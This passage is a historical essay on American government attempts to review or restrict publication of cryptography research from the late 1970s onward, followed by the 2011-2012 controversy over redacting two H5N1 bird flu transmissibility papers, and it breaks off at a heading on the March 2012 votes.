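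Inman was at first puzzled by the interest in encryption because, he later recalled, the only early buyers apart from governments were drug dealers. He went to California to ask academics and industry leaders why they cared, and learned that they expected a large civilian need that the government would not meet. The market was still tiny, with American exports of code devices worth $800,000 in 1978 and $1.8 million in 1979, but the Commerce Department took the forecast seriously enough to commission a study. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, advised the government to support open research, minimize its restraints on exports and patents, and set up a way to settle conflicts between private and military interests.

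### Meyer's letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, on Inman's first day as director, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking the weapons export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Meyer belonged to the IEEE and gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate's intelligence committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

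Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer advised that publication was legal, but he could not rule out prosecution. The university would defend them, he said, but could not pay their fines or go to jail for them. He recommended that the students not speak, partly because a long court case would hurt a doctoral student more than a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig wanted to go ahead until they talked to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman read their papers, and the government did nothing.

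The legal basis for Meyer's warning was weak. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the President's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The NSA's general counsel disagreed. The opinion did little to reassure researchers, because the government kept it private until a House subcommittee released it in 1980.

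In April 1978 the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act instead. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device the previous October. The Patent Office now sent him a secrecy order, under which he faced a fine and prison if he disclosed how the device worked. It did not tell him why, how long the order would last or how to appeal. A group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai also received an order, for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

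Davida protested publicly, and the Patent Office withdrew his order in June. The Seattle inventors first sought help from their patent attorney and their senator, Warren Magnuson, who wrote to the NSA on their behalf. When that failed, they took the story to *Science*, which printed it on 8 September, as Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts. Magnuson then asked the Secretary of Commerce to give them a hearing. They never got one, but the order was lifted by the end of October.

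Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because middle managers had approved it without noticing that the material was already in print. He had authorised the Seattle order himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that in doubtful cases the agency should "err on the side of national security". In a compulsory review of papers, that principle would have favoured secrecy whenever reviewers disagreed. Inman afterwards required a board of senior staff to approve any new request for an order. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations welcomed the change but did not accept error as an excuse, because the law makes the head of the agency responsible for each request.

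Inman also thought the press had treated the NSA unfairly over Davida. He said that a patent applicant wants to profit from his idea, and that the question of secrecy would never have arisen if Davida had published in an academic journal.

### Research grants

The National Science Foundation paid for much of the academic work, which gave the NSA another possible way to influence it. In 1975 a grantee who also worked with the NSA told a foundation official that only the NSA could lawfully fund research on codes. The foundation's lawyers found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials repeated the claim in person, citing a presidential directive. Fred Weingarten, the programme officer who met them, replied that the foundation's lawyers had already checked and found no such law. According to his notes, one or both of them later remarked that they would have to get a law passed.

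Weingarten agreed to send the NSA proposals on cryptography for comment, but he would not accept what he called secret reviews, meaning advice to reject a proposal for reasons the NSA could not give. Within weeks an NSA official wrote to thank the foundation for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants. The head of Weingarten's division, John Pasta, noted internally that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it.

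Reading proposals was a poor way to catch dangerous results. The NSA had reviewed and approved an earlier proposal of Rivest's, and he used the funding to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was worded so generally that the NSA "did not spot the threat".

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. Wallerstein reports that the NSA expected that publishing the results openly would seriously harm national security, and that it wanted both men to contact it about support. Inman gave *Science* a milder explanation, saying that the NSA was starting its own grants programme and that these two proposals looked like good ones to begin with. The accounts are compatible, since an agency that feared the results would have good reason to want to sponsor the work.

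Adleman heard about it on 14 August, when an official telephoned to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. The official called it an "interagency matter". The next day Inman rang to offer NSA money, which Adleman did not want. He asked what would happen if the NSA chose to classify his work and he refused, and he feared that he would lose his funding with no means of appeal. Rivest objected that Adleman's project concerned what makes a computation hard or easy, a basic question in computer science, and that the NSA was stretching the definition of cryptography to cover it.

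The foundation gave way to Adleman and approved his grant on 9 December 1980, but attached the clause on sixty-day review before publication. The clause first said that the foundation expected basic research to need classification only "in very rare instances". It made Adleman responsible for noticing any result that might need classification and reporting it at once. If an agency then classified the work, he had to help secure all his notes and papers on it.

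The foundation justified the clause by citing the referral rule in the executive order on classification then in force. But that rule mentioned employees and contractors, not grantees, and it allowed thirty days for a decision. The clause therefore required more of Adleman than the text of the order did. In April 1982 President Reagan signed a new order that also named grantees.

MIT objected when the foundation proposed the same terms for Rivest. It said that the clause conflicted with its own policy on cryptographic research and was unnecessary, because MIT already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT was willing to show the agency its papers but objected to holding them back while the agency read them. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest got his grant on 25 September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter. He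 may have lost little by the wait, since he had applied a year early by mistake.

### Inman's call for talks

Inman had been looking for a broader arrangement since 1978. An internal panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek a law, or seek voluntary compliance from companies and universities. It advised that the damage was already too serious to do nothing. He sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but according to the NSA's history the bill was "dead on arrival" because the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over anything that touched academic freedom, and Congress wanted to free American trade from that control.

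In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director and asked for a "dialogue" with academics. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, reports that in a speech the following January he said some people feared the government had too much power over private work on codes, but he worried that it had "too little". He proposed that any restriction on publishing should apply only to a central core of critical information, that the government should bear the burden of proof and go to court for approval, and that anyone who lost money should receive prompt compensation. These were better protections than inventors had under a secrecy order.

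In the same speech Inman denied that the NSA had tampered with the Data Encryption Standard, a code for government and commercial use, to weaken it. The denial gave researchers a reason for distrust, although they could not confirm it until much later. Documents that are now public show that the agency had pressed IBM, which designed the code, to shorten its key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so cutting eight bits made trying every key 256 times faster. Corrigan-Gibbs calls Inman's statements misleading, if not incorrect. Hellman and Diffie were already campaigning against the short key, and many of the people Inman hoped to persuade knew that the NSA was suspected of weakening the code.

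### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, took up Inman's call. A meeting that it convened in May 1979 recommended a study group, the National Science Foundation agreed to pay for it, and the Public Cryptography Study Group first met on 31 March 1980. Its nine members were:

- Werner Baum, the chairman, a dean at Florida State University who had been chancellor at Milwaukee when Davida received his secrecy order
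- Ira Michael Heyman, a law professor and chancellor-elect at Berkeley, who became co-chairman
- Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel
- Davida, for the IEEE's Computer Society
- Jonathan Knight, of the American Association of University Professors
- one representative each from the IEEE, the Association for Computing Machinery, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics

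Schwartz was the only member from the government. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who sat in on the second meeting, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some had consulted for the NSA. The members did not request or receive security clearances, so they could not examine the evidence for the danger they were trying to reduce.

To get round this, Schwartz suggested at the first meeting that the group accept provisionally, and on faith, that public work on codes might sometimes endanger national security. On 29 May the members voted seven to one for Heyman's motion to consider "a system of prior restraint", which left open whether the group would finally recommend one. The House Committee on Government Operations was uneasy that the group had taken "unnameable threats" on trust. It also reported that, as late as mid-September, the public members had not received copies of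 the Justice Department's opinion that the export rules were unconstitutional, although the government's side had known of it for two years.

The NSA proposed two versions of a compulsory scheme to be set up by law, one based on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Pierce points out that they would have had much the same effect, because under both it would have been a crime to publish an article in the protected area without an NSA licence. Both covered publications "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security", a definition that Pierce thought would include a great deal of work.

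The group rejected the scheme, partly because its members had no clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary arrangement. The lack of clearances thus worked against the NSA, because members who had assumed for the sake of discussion that the danger was real would not recommend criminal penalties on that basis.

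A September 1980 draft came between the compulsory scheme and the final one. Its drafters called it "largely, but not completely, voluntary". Authors would choose whether to submit papers, but if an author and the NSA disagreed, a committee of five people with security clearances would advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop publication. At its October meeting, the group asked Heyman to revise and expand the voluntary approach.

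### The rules

The group's final recommendation, for a trial period, was a system with the following rules:

- The NSA would decide which areas of research the review covered, after consulting the technical societies.
- It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
- It would return each manuscript promptly, explaining "to the extent feasible" any changes, deletions or delays that it proposed.
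- An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two of them appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
- Authors and publishers had no duty to take part or to accept any restriction.

Sending a paper to the NSA and the journal at the same time meant that the review need not delay publication, which mattered to academics competing for credit, as long as the agency was quicker than the referees. The NSA disliked the arrangement because the referees might see a dangerous paper before the agency had dealt with it. It worried most that a "blockbuster", its term for a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through the system altogether.

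The appeal committee was fairer than the petition process for inventors under secrecy orders, because the NSA's appointees would be in a minority. Members with clearances could also hear reasons that the agency had to keep from the author. The science adviser's three appointees were not fully independent, since the adviser worked for the President. But an author lost nothing by appealing, because the final rules left the author free to publish regardless of the committee's opinion.

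### Davida's dissent

Every member except Davida accepted the recommendation. He wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research on codes from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

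Davida and Schwartz both appeared on television in April 1982, in The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography*. Davida brought two circuit boards. One was an encryption device that he could not export without a licence. The other was a general-purpose computer that he could turn into an encryption device by adding a program. He said that Japan, Germany and Britain made such chips too, so the government could not control the technology. He also thought academics were unlikely to stumble on the NSA's codes, because they did not know what those codes were.

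Schwartz drew the opposite conclusion from scientists' ignorance of the NSA's work. He argued that they could not tell whether a paper would harm the agency, and that the review gave those who cared a chance to find out. He hoped for "some incremental advantage" rather than an end to every leak, and foreign chips and textbooks do not rule that out.

Schwartz had the stronger argument about individual papers, because an author who can refuse the advice loses little by hearing it. Davida said on the programme that he would send the NSA his papers anyway. He objected to the formal system, because the agency could instead ask authors to put it on their mailing lists. He had received a secrecy order three years before the group reported, and the NSA had first sought a law, so his fear of compulsion was reasonable.

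### How voluntary was it?

Authors could legally ignore the NSA's invitation, and the group had turned down the agency's own proposal without suffering for it. But the group's members knew what the NSA preferred. Summarising the agency's position in May 1980, Heyman said that it wanted something like the Atomic Energy Act's control over weapons data, and that the system "would be best if 'voluntary'". The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *A 'threat' to free research* also put "voluntary" in quotation marks, and warned that scientists who refused might bring on harsher restrictions by law.

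That threat was weaker than it looked. Inman's bill had failed, and a new one would have faced the constitutional objection that the Justice Department had already raised against the export rules. Hellman also pointed out that researchers who could not publish would give a hundred talks before they submitted a paper. Inman himself told the House subcommittee that no system would work unless the people it regulated had agreed to it.

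The export rules were a more immediate worry, because officials did sometimes enforce them against scientists. In February 1980 the Commerce Department made the organisers of a California conference on bubble memories, a new type of computer memory, withdraw their invitations to Soviet and East European scientists. The organising society's president understood that he risked a $10,000 fine and a year in jail. Less than a month earlier, the same department had advised Congress against even monitoring technical publications, saying it would be costly and largely ineffective. A cryptographer in 1981 could not predict which approach officials would take, and the penalty for breaking the arms export rules was a fine of up to $100,000 and up to two years in prison.

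Inman made the threat explicit after the group had finished its work. By early 1982 he was deputy director of the CIA, and he twice told scientists that the government might restrict publication of sensitive work if they did not limit it voluntarily. His warnings now covered many fields besides cryptography. William Carey, the head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, said that scientists had reacted "with consternation and disbelief". Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, then described a much narrower sanction. He said that if cooperation failed, the Pentagon might move some of the research it funded at universities back into its own laboratories, though he thought this unlikely.

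The threat of compulsion probably helped persuade the scientific societies to negotiate, but it did not determine the terms, which were far from what the NSA had asked for. Once the system was running, individual authors received only requests, which they were free to decline.

Some scientists thought even a request went too far. A National Science Foundation advisory committee on mathematics and computing called the plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's purpose of furthering basic research. It proposed that authors only inform the NSA of what their papers contained, leaving the agency to go to court if it wanted to stop one. This would have put the burden of acting on the NSA, whereas the Study Group's rules left authors to decide whether to publish despite an intelligence agency's objection.

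## Cryptography after 1981: how the review worked in practice

Many authors accepted the NSA's invitation. In 1982 Wallerstein put the number of papers handled under the Study Group's procedures at about 46. The NSA judged that two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to the satisfaction of all involved. In *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, a January 1988 article for the American Mathematical Society, Landau gives a lower total of 35 papers by 1982 but agrees that the agency asked for changes in two. The counts may date from different months.

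By the time Landau wrote, the total had passed 500. The NSA had stopped giving exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number" of papers. At least one researcher had left work unpublished at the agency's request. In August 1989 an NSA spokeswoman, Cynthia Beck, said that the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received, as Markoff reported in the New York Times article *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (1989).

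If that rate held for the whole period, the NSA objected to about 35 of the first 500 papers, which is more than "a small number" suggests. Beck did not say what happened to the other 7 per cent. Some authors may have made a small cut and published a month later, and others may have given up.

The number of papers submitted is better evidence of how many researchers took part. Between 1982 and the start of 1988, the NSA received roughly 80 or 90 papers a year. Wallerstein had estimated that the whole field published fewer than 100 a year in 1982. The field grew after that, so the NSA did not see every paper, but a large share of authors probably cooperated.

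Counts of submissions leave out papers that authors chose not to send or never wrote because they expected trouble. Pierce mentions a cryptographer who turned down a National Science Foundation grant because he feared the NSA would control his funding and research. Any project he abandoned as a result would not appear in the NSA's figures. Approval rates also don't measure whether the changes that authors did make prevented any harm.

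### The secrecy order on Shamir's identification scheme, 1987

The compulsory secrecy system for patents continued alongside the voluntary review, and in 1987 it affected Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA. At the Weizmann Institute in Israel, he and two students, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige, had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. An ordinary password has to be revealed to be used, so anyone who overhears it can use it later.

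Their scheme relies on arithmetic with remainders. A public registry publishes a number n, the product of two large primes that the users do not know. In a simplified version, each card holds one secret number s, and its owner publishes v, the remainder when 1/s² is worked out modulo n (that is, keeping only remainders after division by n). Recovering s from v is as hard as factoring n. To identify itself, the card proceeds as follows:

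1. It picks a random number r and sends the card reader x = r² modulo n.
2. The reader asks, at random, for either r or r × s.
3. The card sends the number requested.
4. The reader squares it. The square of r must equal x, and the square of r × s, multiplied by v, must also equal x.

An impostor who does not know s can prepare for one of the two requests but not for both, so he fails half the time. His chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. An eavesdropper learns nothing useful, because r is random and changes each round. The full scheme uses several secret numbers at once to save time, and Landau reports that it ran about a hundred times faster than methods based on RSA. It was practical for bank cards and computer logins.

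The inventors applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986. The Patent Office issued a secrecy order at the US Army's request on 6 January 1987, three days before its six-month deadline for imposing secrecy. The order carried the usual threat of a fine and prison. It also required Shamir to warn every American who had already learned of the work and to identify to the Commissioner of Patents any foreigners who had learned of it.

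The list would have been long, because the three men had lectured on the scheme the previous summer in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley. The institute had also been mailing summaries of the paper on request. Richard Outerbridge of the University of Toronto, who had received one, advised readers of an online discussion group to request a copy too, since it was sure to become a collectors' item (Outerbridge, 1987, *Closing the Barn Door, American Style*). He also reproduced an Associated Press interview in which Shamir blamed a bureaucratic mistake, perhaps caused by the application's mention of possible military uses.

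Landau's account supports him. Because of the phrase about military applications, the Patent Office had to show the patent application to all the defence agencies, and the Army asked for an order. Defense Department spokesmen told her that the Army's reviewers would not have asked for it if they had known that the inventors were foreigners or that the work was already public. The NSA's cryptologists knew both facts, but nobody had told the agency about the order before it took effect.

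Shamir was due to present the work at a conference in New York in May. He wrote to the organisers that they must destroy their copies of the paper and warn everyone who had read it, and he asked for their advice. They told colleagues, and several American computer scientists and a New York Times reporter called the NSA. The government withdrew the order within two days, although Shamir waited another month and a half for official notice. He gave his talk on 26 May to about three hundred people and thanked "the NSA guys" for helping behind the scenes. The agency would not comment.

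Landau thinks the order would probably have fallen without the NSA's help. She suggests the agency intervened anyway to keep its comfortable relations with researchers, because it could follow outside work much more easily if they sent it their papers. If she is right, the voluntary system had given the NSA a reason to resist compulsion by another part of the government. She does not conclude that the NSA should review all patents, since in another case the NSA might demand secrecy and the Army might object.

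### Merkle's paper, 1989

Two years later the NSA reportedly asked for a paper to be kept secret, without success. The paper was "A Software Encryption Function" by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's who now worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California. It described two new codes, Khufu and Khafre, and a method called Snefru for checking that nobody had altered a file.

IBM had designed the Data Encryption Standard for special chips, and it ran slowly as a program on an ordinary computer. Merkle designed his codes for ordinary processors, and one code could encrypt four to eight million bits a second on a Sun workstation. Anyone with a suitable computer could have encrypted data quickly without buying special hardware, and a program is much easier to copy and carry abroad than a chip.

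Early in 1989 Merkle gave the draft to several colleagues for comment. Xerox also showed the draft to government officials because it wanted a licence to export a program. Xerox executives told Markoff that the NSA had reviewed the paper and said it preferred that Xerox not publish. Beck said the agency had no record of any review. Both statements could be true if the paper reached the NSA through the export application and Beck checked only the voluntary programme's records, but neither side offered that explanation.

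The agency gave no public reason for objecting, but a likely one is the paper's discussion of S-boxes, the tables that a code uses to scramble data. The criteria for choosing the S-boxes in the Data Encryption Standard were secret, and Merkle argued that designers should instead choose such tables at random by a published procedure, so that users need not fear a hidden weakness. According to the National Research Council, some of the changes the NSA had suggested to the standard appear to have strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack not widely known at the time. If the NSA was protecting knowledge of this kind, it could not have told Merkle why it objected. Readers who saw the paper found no obvious danger in it, and two wrote that its ideas were too close to existing ones to justify suppressing it.

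In July, Merkle told John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant in San Francisco, that Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. Gilmore already had a copy from one of the colleagues who had reviewed it, and he posted the full text on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The post reached more than 8,000 sites worldwide. Gilmore also offered printed copies for $10.

Gilmore (1989) gave his reasons in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*. He wrote that a division of Xerox sold a great deal to the NSA and that the agency had threatened to take its business away. Merkle replied publicly that the NSA had never suggested Xerox would suffer for publishing, that he fully supported the company's decision to defer part of his work, and that he wished Gilmore had not sent out the draft. William Spencer, Xerox's vice president for research,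 also denied that the NSA had pressured the company.

Gilmore's charge was second-hand, and Merkle and Spencer both had an employer to protect, so the evidence for or against a threat is weak. The NSA may not have needed to make one, because a company that sells to an agency has reason to please it. An academic author who received the same request would have had less to lose by refusing.

The government had no way to punish Gilmore. It had neither paid for the work nor classified it, and Markoff reported that Gilmore could not face criminal charges. Gilmore relied on an exemption in the export rules for information already published and available for anyone to buy. He read it to mean that publishing the paper made it legal to send abroad.

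Xerox may have had a civil claim. Steven Bellovin, another participant in the Usenet discussion, pointed out that copyright exists as soon as a work is written, and that Xerox, as Merkle's employer, probably owned the copyright to this paper. The company decided not to sue. A court could have awarded it damages, but copyright protects an author's wording, so another cryptographer could still have explained the same ideas differently. A court also couldn't have retrieved the copies already stored at thousands of sites.

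Several participants who had no objection to open research still thought Gilmore had behaved badly, because scientists share unfinished drafts on the understanding that nobody will publish them. But that custom also defeated the NSA's request, since the draft had circulated for months, without any conditions according to Gilmore, before the agency heard of it. Xerox and Merkle both complied with the request, but Gilmore, who published the draft, had never been asked to take part in the review.

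### Failure or workable compromise

In 1984, Pierce declared the voluntary system a failure. His main evidence was a remark in *The Puzzle Palace*, James Bamford's 1982 book on the NSA, that the researchers the Study Group's proposal was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. The remark was reasonable when the system was new, but it does not fit even the early totals of 35 or 46 papers by 1982, which are substantial for so small a field. The later figures make widespread refusal even less plausible.

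Pierce's stronger point was that the NSA had not bound itself to the Study Group's plan. The agency accepted the plan only tentatively, and according to Bamford it threatened to enforce restrictive laws if researchers did not cooperate. The government showed in another field that it was willing to do so. In August 1982, according to Pierce, three departments threatened export penalties to force more than a hundred unclassified papers out of an international symposium on optical engineering in San Diego. Pierce wanted Congress to replace the export rules on cryptographic papers with a limited statutory review that would satisfy the First Amendment.

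He also compared the review with earlier American attempts at voluntary censorship. In the First World War the government asked reporters to follow rules drawn up by three departments, but this largely failed because newspapers outside the scheme printed the information. In the Second World War, compliance was generally good with the Office of Censorship's narrow code, which identified the types of military information most useful to an enemy. In 1954 the Commerce Department set up an office to discourage businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad, with little effect. The cryptography review had the advantage of a narrow subject, but Gilmore showed that, as in the First World War, people outside the scheme could still publish the information.

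Researchers were still divided in 1989. Davida, who had dissented from the Study Group's report, told Markoff that the NSA had "bullied the academic community". Others thought the government's fears were legitimate and the arrangement workable. Many universities and corporate laboratories cooperated with it, as did the National Science Foundation. Landau had found similarly mixed views a year earlier. Some computer scientists felt that even voluntary review discouraged research, and others disliked the growing share of funding that came from the military, but the suppression they had feared around 1980 had not happened.

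In 1996 the National Research Council reported that the NSA had requested only a few changes and that there appeared to be no long-term chilling effect on academic research. Its source was a 1994 report with Landau as lead author, so the finding does not independently confirm her earlier view. It is still plausible, since academic cryptography flourished. Davida himself called the United States the leading country in cryptographic research, but complained that the research had led to no products.

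His complaint suggests a limit to how much credit the review deserves. The NSA could be lenient about papers partly because the government controlled products by law. As late as 1996, companies needed a licence to export most encryption software and hardware with keys longer than 40 bits. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) adds that the agency turned to funding and national standards after finding it hard to win public support for suppressing research. According to the NSA's internal history, Inman secured a promise that the Office of Naval Research would coordinate its grants with the agency. Standards mattered because a code that never became one was less likely to find buyers, even if its inventor had published it.

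The NSA was not satisfied with the review either. It told Wallerstein that the arrangement set a precedent, and it still feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip past. It expected this danger to grow as companies took an interest in cryptography and more researchers entered the field. A high rate of cooperation is therefore little comfort, because one missed breakthrough could do more damage than hundreds of routine papers the agency had read and approved.

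Inman later concluded that the damage had been smaller than he feared. He recalled that people outside government were slow to adopt the new codes, so foreign communications remained easier to read than the NSA had projected. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Slow adoption explains much of the good outcome, and it would have been just as slow without the review. Inman also changed his mind about the goal. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could supply codes to protect companies as well as the government. By that reasoning, any delay the review caused to useful commercial codes harmed national security, as Hellman had argued in 1977.

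### How the review lapsed

The review has no known end date, and because no law established it, it could end without a repeal. The National Research Council describes the trial that the Study Group proposed as a two-year experiment. Inman remembered that researchers used the review for about a decade before it "fell apart" under what he called an explosion of uses for cryptography, which would put its end around 1991. However, the National Research Council wrote in 1996, using information from two years earlier, that the procedure "remains in effect". The two accounts may both be right, since an invitation to submit papers can stay open long after most authors have stopped responding.

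Inman's explanation also fits Wallerstein's 1982 reasons for doubting that the model would suit other sciences. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. In a group that small, an agency can contact nearly everyone, and authors can ask colleagues whether it treated them fairly. Cryptography itself stopped meeting this condition as businesses took up encryption and the field spread.

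Wallerstein's second reason was the reviewer's expertise. The NSA made and broke codes, so it could judge a paper on its merits and knew how it would affect the agency's own work. Army staff, who lacked this expertise, tried to suppress a result of Shamir's that cryptographers in several countries had already heard in lectures. Few sciences have a government agency that both understands the latest research and uses it every day.

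His third reason was that problem papers were rare. Two in 46 is about 4 per cent, and even Beck's later figure implies only 7 per cent. Most authors therefore had to do little more than mail in their papers, which made it easy to keep taking part. If an agency objected to a third of the papers it saw, authors would have a strong reason to stop sending them, and the reviewer would need far more time for explanations and appeals. Wallerstein thought that these conditions were missing elsewhere, which made it much harder for the government to judge the security impact of any single paper.

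### Federal policy on basic research

Wallerstein's study was an appendix to *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 National Academy of Sciences report that warned against seeking security through secrecy. According to the National Research Council, the report also recommended limiting the use of contract clauses to control scientific information. That advice applied to clauses like the one in Adleman's grant.

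Three years later, in September 1985, President Reagan adopted a similar policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, those results should remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the funding agency should classify it. Agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research except as the law provides.

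The directive therefore discouraged official control of unclassified research. Agencies could still ask for a voluntary review, since an author who can ignore the reviewers' advice is under no restriction. Export control law also remained in place because it rests on statute.

In November 2001 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser to President George W. Bush, confirmed that NSDD-189 remained in effect. No later president appears to have revoked it, but because it is a presidential policy, a president can change it without asking Congress. It covers research that the government pays for, so it neither protects nor restricts a company that funds its own laboratory.

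## Bird flu research, 2011 to 2012: a request to redact two papers

Reagan's directive left agencies free to ask scientists for restraint. In December 2011, the US government asked two research groups and the journals *Science* and *Nature* to remove the methods from two papers on bird flu. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had paid for both studies.

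The papers were about H5N1, an influenza virus that infects poultry across Asia, Europe and parts of Africa. People rarely catch it, and mostly from animals, but it often kills those who do. By mid-2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded 604 human cases since 2003, 357 of them fatal, according to *Making avian influenza aerosol-transmissible in mammals* (2012), a paper by the Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit.

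Until 2011 scientists did not know whether H5N1 could adapt to spread easily between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. They wanted to learn which natural changes health officials should watch for. But details of those changes might also help someone make such a virus on purpose, or lead a less careful laboratory to repeat the work and let the virus escape.

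Seasonal flu infects 10 to 20 per cent of the world's people each year. Thomas Inglesby, a physician who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh, told a Senate hearing in April 2012 that an altered H5N1 that spread as easily would put millions of lives at risk, even if it were a hundred times less deadly than the recorded cases suggested (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012).

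### The first review

In October 2011 the government sent the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises federal agencies on research that could be misused. By then both groups had finished their experiments and submitted their papers. Fouchier had announced his main finding at a conference in Malta in September, though he reportedly declined to name the mutations. The board had faced a similar question in 2005, over papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic virus. It recommended open publication in that case, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

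This time, on 21 November, the board recommended that the journals publish the main finding but leave out the data and methods needed to repeat the work. Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, told the Senate committee that members had unanimously opposed full publication but had split over recommending redacted versions. In an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position to that of physicists in the 1940s.

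The Department of Health and Human Services agreed with the board and passed on its advice. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011) called this advice "non-binding recommendations". It added that the government was working on a way to give the missing details securely to people with a legitimate need for them.

Both journals made their cooperation conditional on that promise. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, wanted a written, transparent plan for giving the omitted information to responsible scientists who asked for it, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). Fouchier's group disagreed with the advice but had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper and had already sent *Science* a new version. Kawaoka's university said it would work with *Nature* on a manuscript that satisfied the board.

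Keim denied that this was censorship. He expected the details to come out eventually, as those of nuclear bombs had, but hoped that a delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start. The restricted access was essential to this aim, because those developers would need the details before everyone else.

### A pause in the research

On 20 January 2012 leading flu researchers, including those who wrote the two papers, announced that they would stop some of their experiments for 60 days. The BWC Implementation Support Unit counts 39 of them and NSABB counts 36. The pause covered work to make dangerous bird flu viruses spread more easily between mammals, and any experiments with the H5N1 viruses that already did. US agencies that conducted or funded such work said they would observe the pause too.

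These scientists stopped their experiments, whereas the physicists of 1939 had continued theirs while arguing about whether to publish the results. Stopping removed the risk of a laboratory accident during the pause, which redacting a paper could not do. The researchers later extended the pause, and it was still in force that November.

On the day of the announcement, 18 leading virologists asked the board to reconsider its view of the papers.

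### The restricted list that never existed

WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February to decide what to do with the papers and the viruses. They read the full and redacted versions of both manuscripts under tight security. They also discussed restricted access, which would require some organisation to decide who qualified, send the details safely to laboratories in many countries, and keep every recipient from passing them on.

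The group found no practical way to do this soon, and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. It preferred full publication, but asked that a safety review and an effort to explain the work to the public come first, and that the researchers continue their pause. Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much. The researchers had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what the editors had removed.

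WHO had invited people involved in the research or in handling the viruses, and people who might help carry out a solution, which may have tilted the meeting toward publication. Keim, who attended, said afterwards that he was disappointed the group had not agreed to publish redacted papers soon. But the practical objections to redaction did not depend on who raised them, and the US government was having the same trouble.

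Part of that trouble came from export control laws. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that they normally exempt basic research, but only while scientists share the results openly. The researchers lost the exemption once they agreed to limit who could read their results. Their voluntary restraint brought the papers under compulsory rules, and they could no longer send the details freely to colleagues abroad. When the board met again in March, foreign experts could read the revised papers only under special licences from the American and Dutch governments, and had to hand back their paper copies.

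Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said officials told members that a system for sharing the papers with only some people "wouldn't be possible". According to the board's November 2012 report, however, officials were still looking for one. In either case, the members had no working system to recommend in March, so the practical choice was between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

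In 1940, Gregory Breit's committee had circulated withheld fission papers to a small number of scientists working on the subject. The flu data had many more potential users, including health officials and veterinary laboratories in every country where H5N1 circulated. Some of those countries had also supplied viruses for research. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's members had agreed that countries should share virus samples and receive a share of the benefits. An American list of approved readers could have damaged that agreement by withholding results from the countries that had provided the samples.

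### The votes of March 2012

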